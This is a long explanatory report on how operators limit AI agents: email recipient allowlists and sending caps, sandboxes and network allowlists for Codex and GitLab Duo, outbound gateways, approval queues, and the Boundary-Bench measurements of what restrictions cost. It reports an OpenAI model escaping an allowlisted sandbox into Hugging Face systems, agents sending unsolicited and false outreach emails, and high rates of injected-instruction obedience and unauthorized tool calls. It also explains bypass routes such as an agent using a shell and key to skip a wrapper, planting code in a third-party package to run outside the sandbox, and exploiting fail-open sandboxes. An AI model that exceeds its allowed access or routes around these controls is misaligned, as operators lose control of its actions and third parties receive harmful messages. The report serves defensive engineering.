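None of the four main experiments tests prompt injection. Munirathinam states that the notice is not a security control, and Liu and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover adversarial injection. A clean record on 300 ordinary rejections is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a deliberate attack. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents built on GPT-4, now a very old model, followed injected instructions about 24 percent of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attack was reinforced.

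The same paper cites a comparison of stated and enforced limits on tools that agents reach through MCP. With only a general instruction in the prompt, agents made unauthorized calls at rates between 48.5 and 68.5 percent. An allowlist in the prompt reduced this to between 4 and 37 percent. When software outside the model removed the forbidden tools from the agent's list, the rate was zero. Even 4 percent is too high when the unauthorized calls send emails or publish packages.

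## Recipient lists and sending caps for agents that use email

Sending email is one of the easier external actions to limit with software, because a program can compare each message's recipients with a list. Nylas and AgentMail, two companies that sell email services for AI agents, document such controls in detail. Their documentation is good evidence of how the controls work, but not of how often they stop a bad email or block a good one.

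Both services can give an agent its own mailbox, which the agent uses through an API (a set of requests one program can send to another) rather than by clicking through a website. The operator's software and the email service can therefore both read the recipients as data, which the AI Village's harness could not do.

### How a service checks a message

Suppose an agent emails a supplier about a delivery, copies a colleague, and blind-copies (BCC) a third address because an incoming email contained an instruction to do so.

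The service first has to find all three recipients. Nylas matches its rules against the To, CC and BCC fields and against the envelope, which is the list of addresses that a sending program gives to the mail server. This list can differ from the addresses in the message. Checking only the To field would find just the supplier.

The service then applies the operator's rules in order of priority. A rule might block any message with a recipient whose domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) is on a certain list. If the third address matches, the service refuses the whole message with error 403, the web's standard code for a forbidden request, so the supplier and the colleague don't receive it either, and no copy appears in the Sent folder. If the service can't look up the list because of a fault, it refuses the message with error 503, which means a later attempt may succeed.

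The message also counts against the account's daily quota, if the operator or the pricing plan sets one. According to Nylas, the service reserves a place in the quota before sending and releases it if the send fails. An account that has used up its quota gets error 429 (too many requests) until midnight UTC.

A message that passes these checks usually goes out at once. If an organisation sends more than five messages a second, the service holds the excess in a queue for up to 90 seconds. The operator can cancel a queued message, but nobody can recall it once it has been sent.

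### Address lists and domain lists

An exact-address list permits individual mailboxes, such as the supplier's order desk, while a domain list permits every mailbox at an organisation. Nylas uses a domain list in its sample code and says that most agents in production need only one or two domains, their own company's and the customer's. A domain list needs less upkeep because nobody has to edit it when the supplier hires someone. But it allows email to the wrong person at the right company, and an entry for gmail.com would allow email to anyone with a free Gmail account. An exact-address list prevents both problems, but it blocks email to the supplier's new employee until someone adds her address.

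AgentMail accepts both kinds of entry. Its *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* says the list for outgoing mail covers new messages, replies, forwards and drafts, and a refused message also returns error 403. The list takes effect with its first entry, so an empty list permits all recipients, unlike in the Nylas sample, where it blocks them all. An operator who deletes the last customer from an AgentMail list may therefore let the agent write to anyone.

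An operator can set these lists for the whole organisation, a group of inboxes or a single inbox. According to AgentMail's *Lists*, a match on the inbox's own list ends the check. A company-wide ban on writing to a competitor therefore doesn't apply to an inbox whose own list allows that competitor.

Nylas' rules for outgoing mail work better as a blocklist than as an allowlist. Its April 2026 announcement of the rules, *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts*, suggests that operators can also use them to permit only vetted recipients. The obvious rule, which blocks a message if the recipient's domain "is not" the supplier's, fails when the supplier is one of several recipients, because Nylas defines "is not" as true only when none of the recipients match. In the example, the supplier matches, so the message goes to all three people, including the one the attacker added. The operator therefore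 has to check each recipient with separate code or allow only one recipient per message.

### Rules at the provider and checks in the operator's code

Such code is usually a wrapper, a small program that receives the agent's proposed message and either passes it to the email service or blocks it. Nylas recommends that the wrapper check an off switch first, then the recipient lists, then the sending cap. With this order, a message to a refused recipient doesn't count toward the cap. The off switch is a setting stored outside the agent's program, so staff can stop the agent from sending mail while it continues to read it.

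A wrapper can use information that the provider lacks, such as which customer's request the agent is working on. It can also apply an hourly cap, which Nylas doesn't offer in its account settings. But an agent can bypass the wrapper if it has another route to the service, such as a shell and a copy of the service's key. A rule at the provider would still apply, so it makes sense to use both.

AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* points out that a list of permitted recipients is a hard limit only if the agent's key can't edit lists. Nylas's examples use the same kind of key to send mail and to create rules, so operators using Nylas should keep the key in the wrapper, where the agent can't access it. Operators with several agents should also test which of them a rule covers, because one Nylas page describes rules for outgoing mail as applying to a group of accounts and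 another describes them as applying to every account in the application.

A wrapper can easily have gaps. The Nylas sample keeps its hourly count in the program's memory, so a restart resets it to zero. It also labels each request with a key so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid sending the email twice. However, it generates a new random key every time the agent calls it, so an agent that tries again after a timeout may send a second copy. Another Nylas sample computes the key from the incoming message the agent is answering, so both attempts have the same key.

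### Replies within an existing thread

An agent that only answers incoming mail doesn't need a general recipient list. The wrapper can take the recipient from the message the agent is answering and let the model write only the text. Nylas recommends this because an instruction hidden in the email then can't add a new recipient. Its version permits only the sender's address and the Reply-To address, where the sender has asked for replies to go. Others copied on the original get no reply unless the operator extends the rule to everyone in the thread.

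The check has to cover the recipients' addresses, because a message can count as a reply and still go to a stranger. Nylas's rules can separate replies from new messages, but they classify any message that refers to an earlier one as a reply, whoever the recipients are. AgentMail's *Reply To Message* lists optional To, CC and BCC fields, so an agent can name new recipients in a reply there too. AgentMail's *Reply All Message* lists no such fields for the separate reply-all request, so its recipients presumably come from the thread. AgentMail also has "reply lists", but these filter the replies an agent receives, not the ones it sends.

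Limiting recipients to people already in the thread doesn't help when the attacker started the thread. If a stranger emails the agent and persuades it to include a customer's order history in its answer, the wrapper will send the answer because the stranger is a permitted recipient.

### What a cap would have done in the AI Village

A sending cap limits how many messages an agent can send, whoever receives them. It is mainly meant to stop a runaway loop, in which an agent keeps sending because of a bug or a stuck task. Nylas suggests starting with caps of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day per mailbox. The daily cap is well below Gmail's limits, which Nylas puts at about 500 a day for consumer accounts and 2,000 for Google Workspace accounts.

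Caps of this size would probably not have stopped the AI Village's outreach emails. Tekofsky counted 300 emails over two weeks, or about 21 a day. That is about a tenth of the daily cap and less than 2 percent of the 1,200 a day that a cap of 50 an hour permits. The suggested caps also apply to each mailbox separately, and four agents sent these emails from their own accounts, so the average was about five a day per mailbox. A burst of emails could have exceeded the hourly cap, but Tekofsky gives only the total, which doesn't show whether the agents sent them in bursts.

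A recipient list that left out the NGOs and journalists would have stopped the first email. It would also have ended the agents' attempt to promote their work by email.

The invented addresses might have triggered a different control. Mail to an address that doesn't exist bounces, and Nylas can pause sending for a whole domain if bounces and spam complaints stay high. It advises customers to keep permanent bounces below 2 percent of recipients over any 24 hours. The Village's rate was probably far higher, since most of its addresses were invented. But Nylas doesn't publish the level that triggers a pause, and it exempts domains that send very little, which might include one that sends 21 emails a day. AgentMail also monitors bounce rates, and it checks a sample of new accounts for sensitive keywords (The Next Web, 2026).

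A cap's effect also depends on what the software counts. The wrapper from Nylas counts messages and allows 50 an hour. The service advises a maximum of 50 recipients per message, so an agent could email 2,500 people in an hour without exceeding the cap. A cap on each inbox is weak if the agent can open more inboxes. AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?* advises customers to send 10 emails from each of 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one, partly to avoid throttling by mailbox providers. An operator who wants a firm limit on how many people an agent can email should count recipients across all of its inboxes.

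### Dry runs and human approval

Recipient lists and sending caps don't restrict what a message contains. For a customer-facing agent, AgentMail suggests a list of all existing customers. If the agent confuses two of them and sends one customer's invoice to the other, the list won't block the message, because both customers are on it.

A dry run can reveal such mistakes before they do harm. The agent works as usual, but the wrapper reports each message instead of sending it. An agent can also use a dry run to plan its work. Nylas recommends at least 14 days of dry runs, with a person checking every recipient, and considers an agent unready if it would have emailed the wrong person even once. It also advises comparing at least 100 messages with what a person would have approved, then starting with a cap of 5 an hour on the first day. Even if all 100 are right, the true error rate could still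 be up to 3.7 percent, as with the rejections in the simulated shop. At 200 messages a day, that would mean about seven bad emails daily.

The reviewer also needs to see the whole message. In the sample code from Nylas, the dry run returns only the To field, so it would not show the blind copy that the attacker requested.

Unlike a dry run, which tests the agent before release, an approval queue holds each real message until a person has read it. In the setup AgentMail describes, the agent saves a draft labeled "needs-approval", and a separate program sends it once a reviewer approves. The label doesn't prevent the agent from sending without review, so the agent's key must let it create drafts but not send messages, replies or drafts.

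If a draft is addressed to someone who isn't on the recipient list, AgentMail refuses to send it and returns error 403, even if a reviewer has approved it. The company therefore suggests two inboxes with separate keys. The agent sends routine mail to known recipients from an inbox with a list, and puts everything else in a second inbox where each draft waits for approval. AgentMail also suggests copying a manager on every email, which takes less work to set up but can't stop an email, because the manager receives it at the same time as the recipient.

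### Agents that have to write to strangers

A sales agent can't use a fixed list of recipients, because its job is to reach people who aren't on the list. For such agents, Nylas recommends hourly and daily caps instead, plus human approval for the first message to each new domain. Later messages to that domain go out without review. This saves reviewers work when the agent has long exchanges with a few companies, but much less when most of its emails go to new domains. Approval by domain is also too broad for shared mail services, since approving one message to a Gmail address would let the agent email every other Gmail user without review.

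Another option is to cap how many different people an agent may contact. AgentMail's *Agent Onboarding* describes limits for agents that open their own accounts. At first, such an agent can write only to the person responsible for it, and if it hasn't named anyone, it can't send at all. Once that person has taken over the account, the agent can write to no more than three different people during its first hour, five by the end of the first day and ten by the end of the first week. *Send limits, and the error codes behind them*, a help page from the email service Mails.ai, describes a cap of 25 new recipients in 24 hours for a new free account. Messages to people the account has already written to don't count toward the cap.

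This restricts cold contact more directly than a cap on messages, but how much it restricts depends on the number chosen. Under AgentMail's rule, a new account could have reached only ten people in its first week, whereas the Village's agents together attempted about 150 emails a week. The Mails.ai limit of 25 a day would have allowed the agents' average of 21 a day, even if every recipient was new and all the emails came from one account. Neither cap depends on whether the recipients want the email.

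Human approval can take that into account, but it requires far more attention. Nylas' *Reach inbox zero with an AI agent* estimates that a user needs five minutes to approve an agent's work on a backlog of 50 messages, and warns that larger batches make the review tedious. At six seconds per message, a reviewer may have time to glance at a recipient or confirm that a newsletter can be archived, but not to check the claims in an email to a stranger. To catch the Village's false statements about Heifer, for example, a reviewer would have had to know what the charity had replied.

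If carefully checking an email takes two minutes, the Village's 300 emails would have needed ten hours of review over the two weeks. An outreach agent that sent 200 first-contact emails a day, the daily cap that Nylas suggests, would need almost seven hours of review a day.

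## Network allowlists in coding-agent sandboxes: Codex and GitLab Duo

A coding agent is harder to limit than an email agent because it does much of its work in a shell. The harness can read each command, but it can't control everything the command sets off. For example, a command to run the tests may start a script, which may start another program that connects to the internet. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, therefore recommends having the operating system apply the limits, so that they cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

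OpenAI and GitLab both document their agents' network limits in detail. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off when it runs on a developer's own computer. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform can run agents on a server, where they may contact a few fixed addresses and any others the customer adds.

### The default limits in Codex

Codex uses the operating system's sandboxing features, such as Seatbelt on a Mac. The operating system starts each command Codex runs with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them, as the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

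Codex's default permission profile, ":workspace", lets commands write inside the project's folder, so Codex can edit the code without asking about every change. But some directories stay read-only, including ".codex", which holds Codex's own settings, and ".git", where Git keeps the project's history. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, this prevents an agent from loosening its own settings or planting a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically. Committing also writes to ".git", so Codex presumably has to ask before it commits.

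Commands can read almost any file that the developer can read. Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from all over the computer, and OpenAI found that restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary jobs. But commands can also read sensitive files, such as a settings file containing an API key (a password for a web service).

With the network off, a command that reads such a key can't upload it, but Codex also can't download a package the developer asked for. Codex's broad read access becomes much riskier if a user turns on unrestricted network access, because every readable secret is then easier to steal. NVIDIA recommends limiting reads to the workspace as well, but doesn't include this in its mandatory controls, which are blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the workspace and protecting configuration files. Codex's defaults roughly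 match these mandatory controls.

The network limit applies to the commands Codex runs but not to Codex itself, which has to send their output to a model in the cloud. If a command prints a key, the key still leaves the computer, though it goes to OpenAI and not to an attacker.

OpenAI also describes a harmful action that the default profile would allow. A project's folder often contains copies of third-party packages, such as the code formatter Prettier. An agent could insert malicious code into Prettier's copy, and Git might not list the change because it is often configured to ignore the packages folder. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make this unlikely.

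OpenAI's *Permissions* also lists a read-only profile and ":danger-full-access", which removes the local restrictions. Users can choose either of these or define their own profile.

A stricter design runs the commands in a separate environment. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from Codex, Claude Code or another agent called Pi in a Linux sandbox. The sandbox contains only the folders the user has chosen, and commands can contact only the hosts the user allows. OpenAI chose not to move Codex's commands to a separate environment because many developers have heavily customized laptops, and reproducing that setup elsewhere takes work. Some jobs also depend on tools that run only on the developer's own machine.

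### Two attempts to block the network on Windows

Windows had no built-in feature that suited Codex, so OpenAI built its own sandbox there. Until then, Wiesen writes, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

The first prototype changed settings that many programs consult before they connect to the internet. Programs that followed the settings sent their traffic to a dead address. Codex also placed fake versions of some connection tools where the system would find them first, so Git and common package installers failed unless the user approved the connection. But any program with its own networking code, even a harmless one, could ignore the settings and connect directly, and Wiesen calls this version only "advisory". The prototype worked only if programs followed the settings, much as a stated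 limit works only if the model follows it.

OpenAI then switched to the Windows firewall, which blocks a connection whether or not the program cooperates. The firewall couldn't single out Codex's commands while they ran under the developer's Windows account, so the current version creates two extra accounts. Codex runs commands that should have no network access under one of them, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from that account.

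This made the sandbox more complicated to install. Setup now needs administrator rights and has to give the new accounts permission to read the developer's files, because Windows normally keeps each user's profile folder private from other users.

### What the Codex model is told

Codex's sandbox works whether or not the model knows about it, but a model that doesn't recognize the sandbox's effects may handle them badly. In the package example, the download from index.crates.io, a site for Rust packages, might fail with the message "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io". The same message can appear when the internet connection is down.

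OpenAI found that Codex could mistake network failures caused by the sandbox for ordinary temporary faults and not ask for network access. It reworded the model's permission instructions to explain that failures to look up a host, reach a package registry or download a dependency are likely to come from the sandbox, and that Codex should then consider asking for wider access. The change is recorded in *Agent IDE*, another project's adapted copy of the Codex code.

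OpenAI describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox limits what commands can do, and the policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before going beyond those limits. In the "on-request" setting, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go further. This form of escalation gives the agent a way to finish the job after a false denial.

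OpenAI's record of the change describes one test, in which Codex builds a new Rust program with a single dependency, and gives no figures on how often the new wording helps. The instruction will sometimes mislead the model. If the package site really is down, for example, the developer receives a request for network access that won't fix anything. The change may therefore lead to fewer abandoned jobs but more requests for people to read.

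### Approval fatigue

People read approval requests less carefully when they receive many of them. NVIDIA's security testers call manual approval the most common protection against prompt injection in coding agents, and warn that users may come to habitually approve risky actions without reviewing them.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports on a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The answers are self-reported, and the survey doesn't show how often these approvals led to harm. But it suggests that even careful programmers pay more attention to the finished code than to what the agent does along the way. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal that the agent had uploaded a file while writing it.

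A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests because the agent doesn't have to ask about actions that stay inside it. NVIDIA also suggests narrow allowlists so that developers don't have to approve connections to the same package site repeatedly. NVIDIA would let the agent read and write in its workspace without approval, except for configuration files, and permit specific operations that a job needs. The agent would have to ask about anything else, but a company could block certain actions completely so that a tired employee couldn't approve them.

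NVIDIA also wants a separate approval every time an agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, and considers it inadequate to approve an action once and let the agent repeat it. This is safer because a connection that was harmless when first approved may later carry stolen data. But frequent requests will cause the fatigue that NVIDIA warns about, so the advice works only if the allowlist covers nearly all of the agent's normal work.

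OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Codex internally. Its network policy allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks those it doesn't want it to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI has also turned on an automatic reviewer for approval requests, which is meant to let routine work continue and stop riskier actions. This leaves people with fewer requests to review, but the automatic reviewer can make mistakes too.

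### How GitLab Duo combines its lists

GitLab Duo can run jobs, called flows, on a runner. This is the same kind of machine that customers use to build and test their code. GitLab wraps each flow in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a program that intercepts every network request and checks its destination against a list of allowed domains. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* names four destinations that are always on the list: the flow's own machine, the machine that hosts its container, the customer's GitLab site, and the GitLab service that Duo flows depend on. By default, a flow can't contact anything else.

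The sandbox also restricts file access. A flow can write to its working directory and to /tmp, the directory for temporary files, but it can't read the folder that holds SSH keys, which give access to other machines. At first, GitLab allowed writes to only one folder inside /tmp. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* explains that models often use /tmp because the habit is deeply embedded in their training data, and that the restriction led them to use fragile workarounds, such as copying a repository into the project's own folder. The proposal found no meaningful security risk in allowing writes to /tmp, and GitLab has since permitted them.

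The owner of a group of GitLab projects can set baseline network rules for all of them, and each project can set its own rules in a configuration file. An administrator of a self-hosted GitLab installation can set the baseline for the whole installation.

The effect of a project's file depends on the mode the owner chose. Suppose the owner allows a package registry, and one project's file adds a payment company's test server. In flexible mode, GitLab merges the two lists, so a flow in that project can contact both. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's addition, so the flow can contact only the registry. In either mode, the project can still block more domains.

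Flexible mode suits a company whose projects use many different services, because the people who know which services a project needs can add them. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* cites connections to outside APIs and MCP servers as reasons to allow project rules. However, the group's list no longer shows everything its agents can reach. In strict mode, the owner has a complete list but must handle every request for a new domain, and a project's maintainers may wonder why an address in their file has no effect.

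An agent can't widen its own allowlist just by editing the project's file on a branch. GitLab reads that file only from the default branch, so a change takes effect after someone merges it, and the customer can require merge approval.

### Runs that continue without the sandbox

None of these rules apply if the sandbox doesn't start. For a flow on a runner, the container image (the software package the flow runs in) must include Sandbox Runtime, and the job needs permission to create the isolated environment. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway and puts a warning in the job's log. The flow can then contact any address the runner can reach.

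According to GitLab's documentation, flows keep running without the sandbox when it is unavailable, which engineers call failing open. But a team could easily miss the warning in the log, since people have little reason to read the log when a job succeeds.

A team can also lose the sandbox by accident when it changes the image. GitLab's guide to the configuration file uses a standard Python image as its example for the image setting, and that image doesn't include Sandbox Runtime. If a team used this image and added only git and curl, which flows need, its flows would work but run without a sandbox.

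GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes the job fail in that case. The setting arrived ten monthly releases after the sandbox became generally available. A group owner can turn it on for every project in the group, and projects can't override it in their configuration files.

The setting checks only whether a command called "srt", short for Sandbox Runtime, is available and works. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation in those projects. A customer who needs a firmer limit can put a firewall on the runner's host, which restricts the flow's traffic whether or not the sandbox starts.

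The setup script, which installs whatever the flow needs, is also risky because it runs before the sandbox starts and has access to the login tokens of the person who triggered the flow. GitLab warns in its security documentation that anyone who can change the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs under a colleague's credentials. It advises customers to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to the file.

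GitLab's rules for agent tools, by contrast, fail closed. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error. Nylas similarly refuses a message when it can't load a recipient list. Withholding tools prevents the agent from doing damage, but also makes it useless until someone repairs the fault.

Failing open doesn't guarantee that flows will run, either. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026), an incident record, describes flows that couldn't start in projects with the default configuration because the sandbox's proxy didn't support WebSocket upgrades, which turn a web request into a lasting two-way connection. The sandbox had presumably started, so GitLab didn't fall back to running the flows without it.

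The rules are easy to get wrong, so GitLab's guide shows customers how to test the sandbox with a flow that logs the results. Testing is more reliable than reading the settings. In GitLab's sample log, the job prints the list of allowed domains before it checks whether the sandbox can start, so a correct list may appear even in the log of an unprotected run. A useful test tries to contact one domain that should be reachable and one that should be blocked. If both attempts succeed, either the list is too broad or the sandbox isn't running.

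### What a domain list can't control

A domain list restricts where an agent can send requests, but not what the requests do. Programmers download JavaScript packages from registry.npmjs.org and publish them through the same address, so an agent that can install packages can also reach the service that publishes them. GitHub has the same problem, because a program can use it to download code and also to post comments or upload files.

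Publishing usually requires a login, so an agent without one can publish in fewer places. But withholding logins is weaker protection against prompt injection, because an attacker's instructions could include a login for the attacker's own account.

A longer allowlist increases the risk of data leaks. GitLab offers a list of recommended domains for package registries and development tools. The list is off by default and has about 170 entries, including GitHub, Amazon's S3 storage and Google's cloud storage. Turning it on will probably mean far fewer failed downloads. But GitLab warns that someone could use these domains to take data out of the customer's environment, and recommends the list only when necessary and in trusted environments. Anyone can rent space on S3, so a rule that permits the whole service also permits space rented by an attacker.

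Even the four fixed destinations can be broad. For customers who use GitLab.com, the site that is always on the list also hosts other people's public projects, which a domain check can't distinguish from the customer's own.

A listed service may also have connections of its own, and an agent that takes control of the service can use them to reach addresses the sandbox would block. GitLab therefore points out that every service on the list adds to what an agent can reach. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped a sandbox that had an allowlist and gained access to internal systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

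The operator therefore has to consider what each service can do and connect to before adding it to the allowlist. InfoQ recommends keeping the list short and making sensitive services check who is calling. These services shouldn't trust a request just because it comes from the company's own development environment.

### Finer rules at an outbound gateway

Operators can control an agent's requests more precisely by sending them through a gateway, a program outside the sandbox that can examine each one. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes such a gateway for customers who run agents on the company's network. The customer writes a short program that receives every web request from the sandbox and can pass it on, change it or refuse it.

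In one of Cloudflare's examples, the gateway allows only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and returns an error for all others. At the JavaScript registry, this would let an agent download packages but not publish them, a distinction that a domain list can't make.

A GET request can still leak data through its URL. The rule also wrongly blocks some programs that fetch data with other kinds of request. Git, for example, normally uses a POST request when it clones a repository over the web. An operator would want to combine the rule with a domain list and make exceptions for tools like Git.

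A gateway can also keep credentials away from the agent. If the agent needs a private code server, it sends a request without a login, and the gateway adds the secret token before forwarding the request. The agent never has the token, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing it. But the agent can still use the token's access. In Cloudflare's sample code, the gateway adds the token to every request for that server, including one that deletes a project if the token permits this. The operator therefore still needs a rule about which requests may use the token.

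For the strictest isolation, Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends blocking all internet access and giving the program only specific functions, such as access to one database. This is like giving an email agent a tool that can only reply to the current message. The approach works well for narrow jobs, but a coding agent often needs ordinary tools that require a normal internet connection, and for those Cloudflare suggests the gateway.

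The rules can also change during a job. Cloudflare suggests letting a sandbox download its packages, then closing the network before the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar approach in the cloud version of Codex, where a setup phase has network access to install dependencies and the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, Codex also removes any secrets the user configured for the setup.

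Opening the network only during setup solves much of the conflict between safety and useful work, because most programs need the network mainly to install packages. But a malicious package could still run code during installation, while the network is open and the secrets are available. Agents also often discover halfway through a job that they need another package. Because the network is closed by then, they have to ask for access, manage without the package or leave the job unfinished.

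## What restrictions cost in completed work: Boundary-Bench and related tests

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Boundary-Bench to measure how much useful work an agent's limits prevent, by running the same tasks with and without those limits. Under the strictest limits, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Both effects varied widely in size between models, and the experiment can't show how much of the drop in completed tasks came from the network allowlist.

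### Three levels of restriction

Boundary-Bench adds limits to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents do on a Linux command line, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. An automatic test then checks the state of the machine. The researchers, at the company Accomplish AI, tested 12 model-harness pairs. They ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four other models in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

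In the control, the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, with unrestricted network access and permission to write anywhere. The "non-root" level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level, "NIST-derived high", draws on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. It allows connections only to 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. It also makes the disk read-only except for the working folder and a few temporary and cache folders, and blocks the remaining ways to gain administrator rights.

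The researchers didn't tell the agents about these limits. An agent found out about one only when an operation failed with an ordinary system error, such as a bare "403" for a blocked domain. The results therefore show how running into limits affects completed work, but not whether advance notice would reduce that effect. Before each run, the researchers ran probes to check that the limits were working. If a required probe failed, they discarded the attempt and started again, so no agent could do well because its sandbox had silently failed to start, as can happen with GitLab's default setting.

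### Lost successes and added cost

Davidovich and colleagues compare each pair only with itself. The success rate is the percentage of its 267 runs at a given level that pass the test. The cost is what the pair spends to attempt all 89 tasks once, averaged over the three rounds. The two measures are:

- change in success = success rate under the limits − success rate in the control, in percentage points
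- change in cost = 100 × (cost under the limits − cost in the control) ÷ cost in the control, in percent

At the strictest level, Grok 4.5's success rate fell 7.1 points, from 82.0 to 74.9, and its cost rose 167.3 percent, from 46.20 to 123.49. At the same level, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest-cost of the three OpenAI models, fell 18.0 points and its cost rose 16.0 percent.

| Model and harness | Control | Non-root | Strictest level |
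|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9%, $45.59 | 72.3%, $50.49 | 74.2%, $58.88 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0%, $46.20 | 73.0%, $81.59 | 74.9%, $123.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4%, $113.89 | 60.3%, $135.58 | 55.1%, $138.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9%, $13.28 | 56.6%, $14.25 | 53.9%, $15.41 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of the 12, but its cost rose by far the most. Luna had the smallest rise in cost and one of the largest drops in success rate. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4 percent.

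An operator can't choose between the models on either measure alone. Dividing cost by tasks completed helps a little. Grok's price per completed task rises from about $0.63 to $1.85, and Luna's from about $0.21 to $0.32. Luna is still much cheaper, but it now completes about 48 of the 89 tasks, while Grok completes about 67. If a person has to finish whatever the agent leaves undone, Grok may well be the better choice.

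These differences are rough. With only three runs per task, some success rates varied by several points between rounds, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a ranking. The results also depend heavily on the harness, so they may not hold for the same model in a different one. When the researchers ran Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, it completed only 34.5 percent of the tasks, even without limits.

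### Seven tasks that no permitted solution can complete

Some of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks have no solution that keeps within the strictest limits. Terminal-Bench's own reference solutions still worked under those limits for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the other 32.

Six of the seven tasks tell the agent to write to a location that the limits make read-only. One asks it to install the graphics program POV-Ray in the system's folder for installed programs. The other task needs a particular file from Hugging Face, which isn't on the allowlist. At least 13 runs still passed that task by submitting the expected number without having the file. The models may have seen the answer in training, but it's impossible to tell from the logs.

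Leaving out these seven tasks shrinks Grok's drop in success rate from 7.1 to 2.4 points and Sonnet's from 18.3 to 13.5. It also shrinks Grok's cost increase from 167 to 68 percent. Grok spent $1.28 on the seven tasks in the control and $47.85 at the strictest level, based on the difference between the researchers' totals for 89 and 82 tasks. About 60 percent of its extra spending therefore went on tasks it had no permitted way to complete.

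An operator would prefer an agent that recognised the conflict early, stopped and said so. AGENTABSTAIN gives credit for this, but Boundary-Bench checks only whether the task is complete, so a low score on the seven tasks doesn't show whether the agent handled them sensibly.

The tests also caused a few false failures. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the folder named in the instructions, but the test looked for it elsewhere. Correcting the test raised the success rate on that task under the strictest limits from 0 to 80.6 percent. The researchers corrected five tests in this way, and two of the corrections changed the results. The main reported losses are slightly too high because they use the original tests.

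### Timeouts, wrong solutions and blocked actions

On the 82 tasks with a permitted solution, average success fell from 72.5 percent in the control to 65.1 percent at the strictest level. Davidovich and colleagues classified a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95 percent of the time allowed, and as an early stop if it ended among the fastest tenth of runs on that task. They counted the other failures as wrong solutions, apart from a few technical errors.

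Timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent of all runs and wrong solutions from 12.8 to 15.5 percent. Early stops barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. So the agents rarely gave up, and instead kept looking for another way until time ran out or finished with a solution that didn't pass.

One statistics task shows how agents can arrive at a wrong solution. The agent has to install a package for the programming language R, but the usual download site isn't on the allowlist. Agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an allowed Ubuntu repository. Almost all of them then calculated the right estimates. But each had installed the package where only its own script could find it, so the test, which opens a new R session, failed every time. A colleague trying to continue the work would have had the same problem.

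Workarounds cost money even when they succeed. The researchers ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the limits. On a task to compile a C compiler, success stayed at about 84 percent, but the typical cost of a run was 2.9 times as high with the limits, which an operator watching only the success rate would miss. On an image-recognition task, success dropped from 90 to 29 percent, with a similar rise in cost. The researchers read all 200 logs from the restricted runs and attributed 97 percent of the cost increase to agents building a replacement for something they couldn't get, usually by compiling tools from source.

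At the strictest level, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete logs contained at least one blocked action. Network refusals occurred in 500 runs, refusals for lack of privileges in 283 and refused file writes in 158. Network refusals made up 90.5 percent of all refusals, mainly because they came in long series. Runs with any network refusal had 10.5 on average, and one had 171. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the network refusals were repeat attempts to reach an address that had already failed in the same run. Many of these may have come from package installers, which retry automatically, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model chose to retry. The logs show no repeat attempts after the system reported that a file was read-only or an operation wasn't permitted.

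On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, runs passed 66.2 percent of the time when no action was blocked and 46.7 percent when at least one was. This doesn't prove that the blocked actions caused the failures, since harder tasks may produce more of both.

### How much of the loss comes from the network allowlist

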